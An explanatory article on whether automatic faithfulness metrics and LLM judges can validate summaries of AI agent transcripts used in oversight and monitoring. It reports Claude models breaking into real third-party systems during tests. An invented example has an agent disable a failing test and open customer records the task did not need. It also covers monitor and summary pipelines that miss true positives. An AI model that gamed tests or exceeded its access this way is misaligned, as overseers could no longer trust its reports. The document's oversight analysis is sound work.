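# Can automatic faithfulness metrics be trusted to check summaries used in AI oversight?

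## Summaries of AI behavior and the case for scoring them automatically

A faithfulness metric is a program that compares a summary with its source text and scores how well the source supports it. Researchers built most of these metrics for news articles and similar prose, but people who oversee AI systems now have a reason to want them too. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by running commands, opening files and using other software) leaves a record of its work that is often far too long for anyone to read. The overseer, the person or team deciding whether the agent's behavior needs action, therefore reads a summary, often written by another AI model. An overseer might rely on a high faithfulness score instead of checking that summary against the record. Whether the score justifies this depends partly on the metric and partly on what the overseer needs to know.

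### Why overseers read summaries

Researchers call the record a transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the word for the log of an agent's work on a task: the starting instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls (commands to other software) and the tools' output.

A single transcript can be too long to read. Transcripts of coding agents often run past 500,000 tokens, according to *Classifier Context Rot*, a paper on AI models that monitor other AI models. A token is a word or part of one, so 500,000 tokens is several novels' worth of text.

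The number of transcripts is the bigger obstacle. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that some of them had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases. A simple scan for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into a hacking incident, drew on only about 1,300 transcripts, but they were so long that the investigators handed much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

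Automated research raises the same difficulty. The forum post *Oversight of automated research via summarisation* describes a hypothetical case in which agents have produced 10,000 pieces of research on AI alignment, and someone must judge from them whether the next agent is safe to deploy. The post proposes that the agents distill what they learned into a short summary, which a human then uses to assess safety.

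Giving people the full list of steps would not ensure that they catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants who worked from a verbose list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had a large effect. A redesigned display, which spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A reassuring score next to a summary could easily raise people's confidence in the same way without making them more accurate.

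### Anthropic's hierarchical summarization

One well-documented system of this kind monitors computer use, a feature Anthropic launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer for a user. The concern was harm that is visible only across many interactions. For example, a request to click a button on a website may come from a developer testing a page or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single interaction isn't enough to tell which. Ordinary safety classifiers give each interaction a score, and developers typically train them on known harms. In February 2025, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described a method that Anthropic had begun to use alongside such classifiers.

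In the first stage, a language model compresses one interaction, including the user's whole input and Claude's output, into an interaction summary. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of mixed text and images. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.

Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single context window, the text a model can process at once. The model then combines them, usually all those from one user, into a usage summary that breaks the activity down by type, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions that a human can check. The model also assigns a harm tier, using a scale with examples in the prompt, and staff use the tier to decide what to review. Because the prompt also tells the model to flag overtly harmful activity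 of unlisted kinds, it caught attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. Human reviewers read the flagged material, and if they confirm a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

Because all of this depends on the interaction summaries, members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared a sample of them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original inputs and outputs. Some came from real use and some from internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to misuse the system as a test). The raters assessed whether each summary was accurate, with no invented content, and complete, with every important aspect included. They answered "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No", using "Mostly" for minor deficiencies and "Partially" for major ones. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding about harm, which meant "Mostly" or better, and 98%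 complete enough.

Those are good results, and they came from the right sort of comparison, with people judging single summaries against the source. But the evidence is thin, because Sumers and colleagues report neither the number of summaries nor how often two raters agreed. The remaining 4% were not accurate enough, so if errors are spread evenly, a usage summary built on 300 interaction summaries relies on about a dozen that fall short.

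Usage summaries were harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences about a whole pattern of activity. The team checked them in the course of its work. A reviewer read the usage summary and, if it seemed to describe a violation, then read the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries highly reliable. But the procedure, as they describe it, is much better at exposing false alarms than misses, because the reviewer had no reason to open the prompts when a summary looked innocent.

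Near the end of the post they name "automated measures of summary quality" as their current focus. Anthropic does not appear to have published any such measures since, though it may well use some internally. Its Risk Report of February 2026 does describe how it uses summaries to monitor the coding agents that its own employees use. A supervising model flags on the order of 10,000 cases a week, a classifier removes common kinds of false alarm, and a recursive summarization tool condenses the rest. One researcher reads the summaries and about 20 transcripts, or one transcript for every 500 initial flags. Anthropic tested the supervising model, which caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks in the largest of four trials, but in the same passage it gives no figure for the quality of the summaries.

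By August, researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes that month's edition at length. After the monitors, a false-positive filter combined with a hierarchical summarization tool cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases this stage also lost most of the true positives. It is unclear how much of the loss came from the summaries and how much from the filter. This matters because a bad summary misleads the person who is supposed to catch the problem, while a bad filter needs a separate repair. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticizes more generally what companies publish. Outsiders can learn how often Anthropic's monitors flag a synthetic attack, but not how often the flagged transcript survives the later filters and reaches a human. The volume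 is also growing. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

People cannot rate this many summaries by hand, and companies that sell summarization software already offer an alternative. *Summarization automatic evaluation*, Google Cloud's documentation for one such product, describes manual grading as slow, expensive and subjective. Google replaces the human graders with LLM judges, large language models that grade a summary against its transcript and can get through hundreds of conversations in 20 to 30 minutes. To score accuracy, according to *Summarization automatic evaluation metrics*, the judge splits the summary into points and marks each one as accurate or not, with a reason. The resulting score is a percentage.

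Google Cloud recommends its scores for validating changes of model or prompt, and Sumers and colleagues wanted theirs for exploring summarization techniques. For these purposes, it is enough for a metric to be right on average over many summaries. An overseer who uses a score in place of a human check needs it to be right about the particular summary being checked, which is a much stronger requirement. People can easily slip from the first kind of use to the second because both rely on the same score.

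### Source, faithfulness, factuality and completeness

The source of a summary is the text it condenses, here usually a transcript. When a summary condenses other summaries, it matters which text is meant. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), a study of written narratives about what an agent did, distinguishes between comparing the narrative with a report and comparing it with the behavior in the agent's original execution trace. Only human raters compared the narrative with the trace, because that comparison required a human-annotated reference. The same distinction applies to Anthropic's system. If an interaction summary wrongly described a click farm as website testing, a usage summary that repeated the description would match the interaction summary but misrepresent the transcript.

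A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it, where a claim is one checkable statement. Factuality means truth about the world. A summary can be faithful without being factual if its source is wrong. For example, if a test program prints a false total, a summary that repeats the total is faithful but not factual. Some papers use "factuality" to mean faithfulness, and both Anthropic's raters and Google Cloud use "accuracy" for roughly the same thing.

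A summary is complete if it leaves out nothing its reader needs. Completeness, unlike faithfulness, therefore depends on who is reading. For example, a manager may read a summary of a transcript to learn whether a repair is finished, while an overseer may read a summary of the same transcript to learn whether the agent behaved properly.

AI researchers also use "faithfulness" in another sense, for whether the reasoning that a model writes out matches the computation that produced its behavior. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses this sense when it lists a "faithfulness limitation" on the monitoring of written reasoning. Anthropic ran into the problem with its break-ins, where one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. The company at first reported that the model had believed this. After further experiments, it judged the reasoning biased and conceded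 that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from the model's own statements. Yet a summary with the sentence "The model stated that it was in a simulation" would have been faithful to the transcript. A metric that compares summaries with transcripts cannot show what the model computed.

### One agent, three summaries

An invented case makes the distinctions concrete. A company tells an agent to fix its payment module. The agent edits the module and runs the test suite, which has 256 tests. One test keeps failing, so the agent disables it, and the other 255 pass. It deploys the result to staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system. Along the way it opens customer records that the task did not require. Here are three possible summaries:

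- Summary A: "The agent edited the payment module, ran the test suite and deployed to staging. 255 tests passed."
- Summary B: "The agent edited the payment module, ran the test suite and deployed to staging. All 256 tests passed."
- Summary C: "One test kept failing, and the agent disabled it. The agent also opened customer records, which the task did not require."

Summary A is faithful because the transcript supports every claim in it, but an overseer who does not know the size of the test suite will read it as reporting a clean success. Summary B contains a false number, so any decent metric should score it below A. Replacing B with A would barely help the overseer, though, because neither summary gives a reason to open the transcript.

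Summary C does give a reason. It omits the deployment, so a release manager would find it incomplete, but it contains the two facts someone might have to act on. It is also the hardest of the three to verify. Probably no line in the transcript states that the customer records were unnecessary, so a reader has to infer this by comparing the task with what the agent did. A metric that looks for a supporting passage could therefore lower Summary C's score for this remark, even though it is the most useful remark in the most useful of the three summaries.

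### The argument for relying on a score

Anyone who lets a high score replace a human check relies, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with five premises:

1. The score reflects the source's support for the summary, and not something that merely accompanies support. Summaries A and B share almost every word. A metric that in effect measured shared vocabulary would hardly tell them apart.
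2. The score agrees with competent readers about single summaries. A metric can rank two summarizers correctly over a thousand examples and still be wrong about the summary in front of the overseer. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* includes a check of this general kind, a comparison of an LLM judge with human raters before any use at scale.
3. The score still agrees with them when someone has selected, trained or written summaries to score well. A developer might keep the best-scoring of twenty drafts, or use the score as a training signal for the summarizer. The summaries that result may be unlike any on which researchers tested the metric.
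4. The score still agrees with them on long technical transcripts. In a record of 500,000 tokens, the disabled test may amount to one changed line of code.
5. From a supported summary the overseer learns what matters, and the record behind the summary is true. Summary A fails here however good the metric is. If the agent had altered the test log, even a summary that left out nothing in the log would mislead.

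If all five hold, the overseer can act on a high-scoring summary and leave the transcript unopened.

Better metrics could in principle establish the first four premises, but not the fifth, which concerns the choice of what to report and the honesty of the record. Some uses of a score also need only part of the argument. A team choosing between two summarizers can manage without agreement on single summaries, and a team that never selects or trains on the score has less reason to worry about summaries drifting towards it. Anthropic's reviewers opened the cited interactions before they acted, but they relied on the summaries alone in the cases they passed over. In those cases, an automatic score would have to replace a reader's check.

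## How faithfulness metrics compute a score

A person checking a summary looks in the transcript for each thing the summary reports. Different faithfulness metrics automate different parts of that work. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, sort them into four groups: metrics that use entailment models, metrics that generate and answer questions, models trained specially for the task, and prompts to a large language model. ("Factuality" in their title means faithfulness.) Two other techniques also matter here: word overlap, which is older than all four groups and which researchers still report widely, and splitting a summary into claims, a step that several kinds of metric can share.

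### Word overlap

The oldest metrics compare a summary with a reference, which is a summary of the same text that a person wrote. They count shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, so "tests passed" is a 2-gram. The most common one for summaries is ROUGE:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams in the reference that also occur in the summary) ÷ (all n-grams in the reference)

*ROUGE* (2004), the paper that introduced the metric, calls the human-written references "ideal" summaries. A variant, ROUGE-L, replaces the count of matching n-grams with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the reference, with gaps allowed.

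BLEU comes from machine translation and measures precision where ROUGE measures recall, *WRDScore* (2024) explains. It starts from the share of the summary's own n-grams that occur in the reference. A very short text could score perfectly on that, so BLEU adds a penalty for brevity:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the summary's single words that match, p₂ the share of its word pairs, and so on. BP equals 1 if the summary is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the summary.

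Neither formula uses the source, so these metrics measure resemblance to a good summary rather than faithfulness. Suppose Summary A, from the three invented summaries of the payment agent, were the reference. Summary B, which falsely says "All 256 tests passed", shares 16 of A's 17 words, so its ROUGE-1 would be 0.94 and its BLEU about 0.80. Summary C, which reports the disabled test and the customer records, shares six words with A, three of which are "the". Its ROUGE-1 would be 0.35, and its BLEU would be zero because it has no run of three words in common with A.

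A more informative reference makes this worse. Suppose the reference is "255 of the 256 tests passed." Then "255 tests passed" and "All 256 tests passed" each match three of its six words, so both score 0.50 on ROUGE-1. On ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, the false sentence scores 0.40 and the true one scores 0.20, because the reference contains "256 tests" but not "255 tests".

An overseer usually has no reference, because writing one would require reading the transcript, which is the work the metric was supposed to save. Comparing the summary's words with the transcript instead wouldn't help much, because a record of a run with 256 tests probably contains nearly every word of Summary B. BERTScore, a later metric, matches words by numerical representations of their meaning. This helps with synonyms and paraphrase, but the representations of "255" and "256" are probably very similar.

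Researchers know these limits and use the metrics anyway. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, counted 634 uses of automatic metrics in conference papers from 2023. Of these, 95 were BLEU, 92 were ROUGE and 18 were factuality metrics. Many of those papers were about translation or dialogue and weren't trying to measure faithfulness. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, attribute the popularity of n-gram metrics largely to how little computing they need.

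### Entailment between sentences

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities: that the premise supports the hypothesis, that it contradicts the hypothesis, and that it does neither. Entailment is much closer to faithfulness. A metric can use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and take the probability of support as the score.

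Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models failed. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to the length of the texts, since researchers had trained the models mostly on pairs of single sentences. In one example, a model given a whole document and a summary with one unsupported sentence returned a 0.91 probability that the document supported the summary. When given the same material one pair of sentences at a time, the model identified the unsupported sentence.

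Their metric, SummaC, runs the model on every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence. For that example, with four source sentences and three summary sentences, the probabilities of support were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
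| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The program takes the highest value in each column, which is the strongest support any source sentence gives for a summary sentence, and averages the three values to get a score of 0.67. Without the third summary sentence, the score would be 0.985.

One stray high value can determine a column's score, so Laban and colleagues also built a second version. It sorts each column's values into a 50-bin histogram, which a small trained layer converts into a score for the corresponding summary sentence. The summary's score is still the average of its sentence scores.

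Taking the maximum makes sense if one source sentence is enough to establish each summary sentence. That assumption fails for Summary C, because its remark about the customer records depends on both the task instruction and the much later file access. The maximum also ignores contradictions. Suppose the agent had written "All 256 tests pass now" halfway through its work, but the test log showed otherwise. The agent's sentence would give Summary B's false claim a value near 1, and the log would not lower it.

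Entailment models are still in use. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applies a small one to 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by three large language models. It scores each summary by the fraction of its sentences whose probability of support exceeds 0.5. However, it treats the whole trial record as a single premise, which is close to the setup SummaC was designed to avoid.

### Questions and answers

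Another way to test a summary is to ask the same question of the summary and the source and see whether the answers differ. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, divide the procedure into four steps:

1. A program picks out phrases in the summary, such as names and noun phrases, to serve as answers.
2. A model writes a question for each answer.
3. A second model answers the question from the source alone.
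4. The program scores how well the two answers match.

Some generated questions are bad, so the program first drops any that the model cannot answer even from the summary. A remaining question with no answer in the source scores zero, and the metric averages the scores over all remaining questions.

Fabbri and colleagues give a toy example in which the source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." An entailment metric finds almost no support for the summary and returns 0.08. A question-answering metric generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", gets "the Rockets" from the source, compares that with "the Bucks" and returns 0.20. Both scores are correctly low, but the question-answering metric's mismatched answers also show a reader what is wrong.

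The score depends heavily on how the program compares answers. One common measure is the F1 score, which combines the shares of each answer's words that also appear in the other. For Summary B, the question might be "What passed?", with "all 256 tests" as the summary's answer and "255 tests" as the source's. They share the word "tests", so F1 is 0.4, and the summary gets partial credit for a false number. F1 can also give a correct answer no credit. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) point out in *QuestEval* that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" score zero against each other although they name the same organization. Fabbri and colleagues therefore also tried a comparison model trained on 40,000 human judgments of answers.

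QuestEval, the metric that Scialom and colleagues built, asks questions in both directions:

- Precision is the average F1 over questions written from the summary and answered from the source.
- Recall is the weighted share of questions written from the source that the summary can answer.
- The final score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Recall makes this metric sensitive to omission, which is rare among faithfulness metrics. A question such as "Which test did the agent disable?" has no answer in Summary A, so A would lose points if the question carried enough weight. But the weights come from a model trained to predict which questions human-written news summaries answer. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that readers differ, and mention that the buyer and the seller may want different facts from the same contract. An overseer looking for misconduct is a long way from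 a news editor. (Recall also gives credit for any answer the summary contains, including a wrong one.)

Fabbri and colleagues leave out questions generated from the source because they may mix relevance into a measure of faithfulness. When the two are mixed, the final formula gives the same score, 0.67, to a summary with precision 1.0 and recall 0.5 and to one with precision 0.5 and recall 1.0. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether a summary leaves things out or gets things wrong.

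### Models trained to check support

Researchers can also train a model on examples that resemble the checking task, instead of adapting a general entailment model. AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, is a mid-sized language model trained on several tasks that involve comparing two texts, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering. *CHI* (2026), a paper that proposes a newer metric, reports that AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. It scores each sentence against each chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores. This method is nearly the same as SummaC's, but the source pieces are larger, so a summary sentence can draw on several source sentences if they fall in the same chunk.

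*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker trained on far less data, about 35,000 examples. About 21,000 of them come from an existing collection of hard entailment problems. The other 14,000 are synthetic, because real errors are expensive to label and older collections contain few claims that combine several facts from different places.

One way of making the synthetic examples starts from a human-written claim, such as "The agent disabled a failing test and deployed to staging." (The example is invented, but the steps are the paper's.) A language model splits the claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination, such as "Test 112 failed on every run" and "The agent set test 112 to be skipped." GPT-4 then writes a document that paraphrases all these sentences, and the claim and document become a supported example. Next it writes the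 document again without one of the sentences. If a further check by GPT-4 confirms that the new document no longer supports the fact, the same claim and the new document become an unsupported example. The two documents look nearly alike, so the model in training can't rely on a document's general resemblance to the claim.

In the other method, GPT-4 summarizes a section of a real document in one sentence. The procedure then removes the section's sentences one at a time and determines after each removal whether the remaining text still supports the summary. The resulting checkers are small (one has 770 million parameters). They roughly match GPT-4 on the paper's own benchmark and cost about 400 times less to run.

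The checker scores each claim against a document, and a score above 0.5 counts as supported. Any other score counts as unsupported, whether the document contradicts the claim or merely fails to establish it. An overseer would care about that difference. For example, "All 256 tests passed" and the claim that the customer records were unnecessary would both be labeled unsupported, although the transcript contradicts the first and only fails to state the second outright.

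MiniCheck also assumes that a single document is enough to check each claim. Its training examples teach it to combine information from different sentences, which is necessary for checking Summary C's remark, but the synthetic documents in those examples average under 200 words. In a long transcript, the task instruction and the file access would probably be in different chunks, so MiniCheck would never receive them together.

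### Splitting a summary into claims

A sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in biographies by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore break a text into claims, which they call atomic facts. The score is a simple fraction:

FActScore = (claims that the source supports) ÷ (all claims in the text)

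In the automatic version, one language model extracts the claims. For each claim, a search program retrieves passages from the source, and a model uses them to label the claim "True" or "False". Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the source. For a summary of an agent's work, the source would be the transcript.

*FActScore* states three assumptions behind scoring a summary by the fraction of its claims that the source supports, and all three are questionable for agent transcripts. The first is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, but people can disagree about what a task required. The second is that every claim matters equally, so a claim about a disabled test counts the same as one about an edit to the payment module. The third is that pieces of information in the source do not conflict, but an agent's commentary may well conflict with the output of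 its tools. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the same assumptions.

The fraction also measures precision but not recall, as Min and colleagues emphasize. In their example, a short biography of Mary I of England has high precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession, which she had to do to become queen. They recommend reporting the average number of facts next to the score. *TrueBrief* (2026), which uses a similar claim-splitting score, found that longer responses tended to be less faithful. It averages faithfulness with a completeness score so that a model gains less by writing very little.

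*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the procedure by extracting claims from the source article and checking whether the summary supports them. This measures how much of the article's information the summary keeps. It works for a news article with about 20 claims, but a transcript of 500,000 tokens might yield thousands, and a summary would rightly omit nearly all of them.

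### Large language models as judges

The simplest method to set up is to give a model the source and the summary and ask it for a grade. Ramprasad and Wallace did this with GPT-4o-mini. Malin and colleagues used a smaller model and tried two kinds of grade. One was a rating on a five-point scale. The other was a yes-or-no verdict, adjusted by the probability the model had assigned to it, so a low-probability yes scored lower than a high-probability one.

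*Averaging Bias* (2026) uses an explicit rubric and gives a judge the whole source and one sentence of the summary. The judge may answer "faithful" only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim, and must choose "not faithful" when in doubt. These rules are sensible for catching invented claims, but a judge that applied them strictly would probably mark the second sentence of Summary C "not faithful", because the point about the customer records takes more than a trivial inference.

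Judges can also check a summary claim by claim, as Google Cloud's does. A stricter prompt would require the judge to quote the passage that supports each claim. A program could then confirm that the quotation occurs in the transcript, and a person could open the transcript at that spot. The quotation might still fail to prove the claim, but the person could check that in seconds. For Summary C's remark, the judge would have to cite two passages and explain how they support it together.

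A judge can connect passages that are far apart, as long as the source fits in its context window, and it needs no training data of its own. But its grades are harder to trace than SummaC's values, because SummaC's table shows which source sentence produced each one. A grade alone doesn't show which parts of the source the judge used, or whether it relied on its general knowledge of the subject instead.

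In 2026, researchers use these methods side by side. TrueBrief has GPT-4o grade responses directly and also check them claim by claim, while Faithful by Design relies on a small entailment model. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) says that entailment-based metrics and model-based checks catch coarse errors such as swapped names and flipped negations. But it warns that summaries by large language models often contain subtler distortions, such as reversed causes and shifted quantities (like the "256" in Summary B).

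### The three summaries, scored

The share of supported claims is the easiest of these scores to work out by hand. In the example below, the checker compares each claim with short passages of the transcript. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Summary | Claims the checker confirms | Claims it does not confirm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent edited the module; it ran the test suite; it deployed to staging; 255 tests passed | None | 4/4 = 1.00 |
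| B | The agent edited the module; it ran the test suite; it deployed to staging | All 256 tests passed | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| C | One test kept failing; the agent disabled it; the agent opened customer records | The task did not require the records | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Summary A, the least informative, scores highest, and the false summary ties with Summary C, the useful one. A's perfect score is correct. C's score is a mistake that a better checker could fix, since a judge with the whole transcript might confirm the remark about the records and raise C to 4/4. C would then only tie with A, because the fraction doesn't reward a summary for mentioning what an overseer needs to know.

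### Four design choices

Building a faithfulness metric requires deciding what to check, what evidence to check it against, how to combine the results, and what score is good enough. Each decision can change the outcome for the same summary.

The unit of checking may be an n-gram, an answer, a sentence or a claim, and the same text can be split into claims in different ways. An extractor might split "All 256 tests passed" into "There were 256 tests", which is true, and "All of the tests passed", which is false. Summary B would then score 4/5, or 0.80, and the false summary would score higher than the useful one. Extractors do differ in practice. When A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models had several models extract claims from articles, GPT-4o produced about 22 per article on average and Gemma-27b about 14.

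A metric can use the entire source as evidence or retrieve only the parts that look relevant. Retrieval takes less compute, and for very long sources it may be the only option. But search programs typically return passages that resemble the claim. A search on the claim about customer records would find the places where the agent opened them. It would probably miss the task instruction, which matters because it doesn't mention customer records.

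Most of these metrics average their results, so a long summary can score well despite a serious error. One false claim among twenty leaves a score of 0.95. An average also doesn't show what kind of errors a summary contains. *CHI* notes that a summary with three wrong names gets the same score as one with three wrong numbers. The alternative is to fail any summary that contains an unsupported claim. Summaries B and C would both fail under this rule. Laban and colleagues use roughly the same rule to label the summaries in their test data, although their metric uses an average.

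Finally, someone has to choose the threshold above which a summary passes. MiniCheck uses 0.5 for each claim by default. Fabbri and colleagues set a separate threshold for each metric, using news summaries that people had already labeled. To do the same, an overseer would need labeled summaries of transcripts, and a threshold that suits news summaries may not suit those. With the scores in the table, a threshold of 0.7 would pass all three summaries, and one of 0.8 would pass only A. No threshold could pass C and reject B, because their scores are equal.

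## What it means for a faithfulness score to be valid

In the worked example, Summary A scored 1.00 and Summary C scored 0.75. The arithmetic doesn't establish that these numbers measure faithfulness, because there is no measure known to be correct to compare them with. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, which they call constructs because nobody can observe them directly. A test has construct validity to the degree that evidence and theory support reading its scores as a measure of the construct. The first premise of the argument for relying on a score is that it reflects how well the source supports the summary, which is a claim of construct validity.

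### Ruling out other explanations

Some tests need very little theory. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but if scores on a block test predict who will do the job well, the test is worth using. Psychologists call the outcome being predicted, here job performance, a criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the harder case, where no available criterion fully defines the property being measured.

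In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, −1 that one rises as the other falls, and 0 that there is no such relationship.) That correlation can be used to predict sweating without knowing what the test measures. But anyone who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition, which would also make students sweat over a failed exam. Further evidence can separate the two. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with vocational aims, as we would expect if the test measured anxiety rather than ambition.

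A faithfulness metric's scores can also have rival explanations. If the scores agree with people's verdicts on news summaries, the metric may be detecting whether the source supports each summary. It may instead be detecting copied wording, if the summaries people approve of tend to copy more. The two explanations lead to different predictions about Summary B's score, because its false claim uses words from the transcript.

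Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects constructs with one another and with observations. A small network for faithfulness could include three such laws. Deleting the source passage that supports a claim should lower the score. Rewording a claim without changing its meaning should not affect the score, and neither should adding a true but trivial claim to a fully supported summary.

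Agreement with human ratings is not enough to validate a faithfulness metric, because the ratings may be no more valid than the test, as Cronbach and Meehl warn. They describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Someone who labels summaries of long transcripts can likewise overlook the disabled test, in which case a metric that disagrees with the label is right. A measure can also become more trusted than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot, but came to trust them over touch because they gave such regular results, for example on melting points. A faithfulness metric could in principle become more reliable than its human raters, but someone would have to show this, perhaps by finding that raters change their minds once they see the passage that the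 metric picked out.

### Reliability

A score that changes at random can't measure anything well. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true scores:

Reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X = 1 − (variance of E ÷ variance of X)

In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this theory to metrics for generated text. They ran each metric twice on the same outputs and found that most were stable, while LLM judges varied more. This noise limits validity, because two noisy measures can't agree closely even if both measure the same thing. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a metric has a reliability of 0.81 and the human labels have 0.64, the expected maximum is √(0.81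 × 0.64) = 0.72.

But a reliable score may still measure the wrong thing. ROUGE gives the same score every time it compares the same two texts, but it measures shared words rather than faithfulness. An LLM judge can also be consistently wrong. It might approve Summary B on all five runs because each time it relies on the agent's mistaken remark that all the tests pass. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the same point about raters who agree because they all see the same distorted input. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that it surveyed, 26 didn't report even an agreement statistic corrected for chance, though the papers were chosen to cover known problems rather than at random.

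The two faults need different remedies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones. Averaging several runs of a judge reduces random errors, but it would not correct a mistake the judge keeps making about Summary B.

Reliability also depends on what someone wants to measure. Xiao and colleagues compared 17 summarizers on 100 news articles. On METEOR, another word-overlap metric, the summarizers' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.38, and a difference of less than 0.07 between two summarizers could be measurement error. This calculation treats variation in a summarizer's scores from article to article as noise, which makes sense for comparing summarizers. But that variation matters to an overseer, who needs to know whether the summarizer got a particular transcript right. A metric can therefore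 be very reliable for averages while its reliability for single summaries remains unknown.

### From the concept to the number

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought construct validity into the study of computer systems that make decisions about people. One of its examples is a kind of model used to select the US patients with the greatest needs for programs of extra care. The models predicted the cost of care and treated it as need. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients that one model selected were Black. A model like this could predict costs perfectly and still fail to select the patients with the greatest needs, because the mistake is using cost to measure need.

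*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels in order to separate the steps at which such mistakes can enter. The table applies these levels to faithfulness.

| Level | Meaning | Example for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the word | The summary sticks to the record, gets things right and doesn't mislead |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that says what to observe | The transcript supports every claim, under stated rules about what counts as support |
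| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces a score | A claim extractor, a checker and a rule for averaging |
| Measurement | The result | 0.75 for Summary C |

They observe that AI researchers often jump from the first level, the broad concept, to the third, the measurement instrument, without stating a definition in between. The definition is then implicit in the instrument, where it is hard for people who aren't engineers to dispute. Defining faithfulness as "supported by its source" leaves several choices open, even though it sounds complete.

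A definition of faithfulness has to specify how much inference a summary may make. Summary C's remark that the task did not require the customer records fails under a rule that demands explicit support, but passes if summaries may include whatever a competent reader would conclude from the whole transcript. The strict rule is easier to apply consistently, but it would penalize much of what an overseer wants a summary to report, because transcripts rarely state that an action was improper.

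Errors also differ in severity. If a summary gives 14:05 as the time the agent ran the tests and the log records 14:06, this error lowers the ordinary share of supported claims as much as the false "256" does. A weighted score could count it less, but someone would have to decide what matters to the reader, and the score would no longer measure support alone.

Hedged claims are hard to contradict. Take the sentence "The agent may have opened customer records." If the transcript shows the agent opening them, the sentence is in a sense supported, but it presents a fact as only a possibility. If the transcript contains no sign of it, the sentence still isn't strictly false. One possible rule is that the summary's confidence must match the evidence, in which case the sentence fails both times. Another is to ignore the hedge and check whether the agent opened the records, so that the sentence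 passes in the first case and fails in the second.

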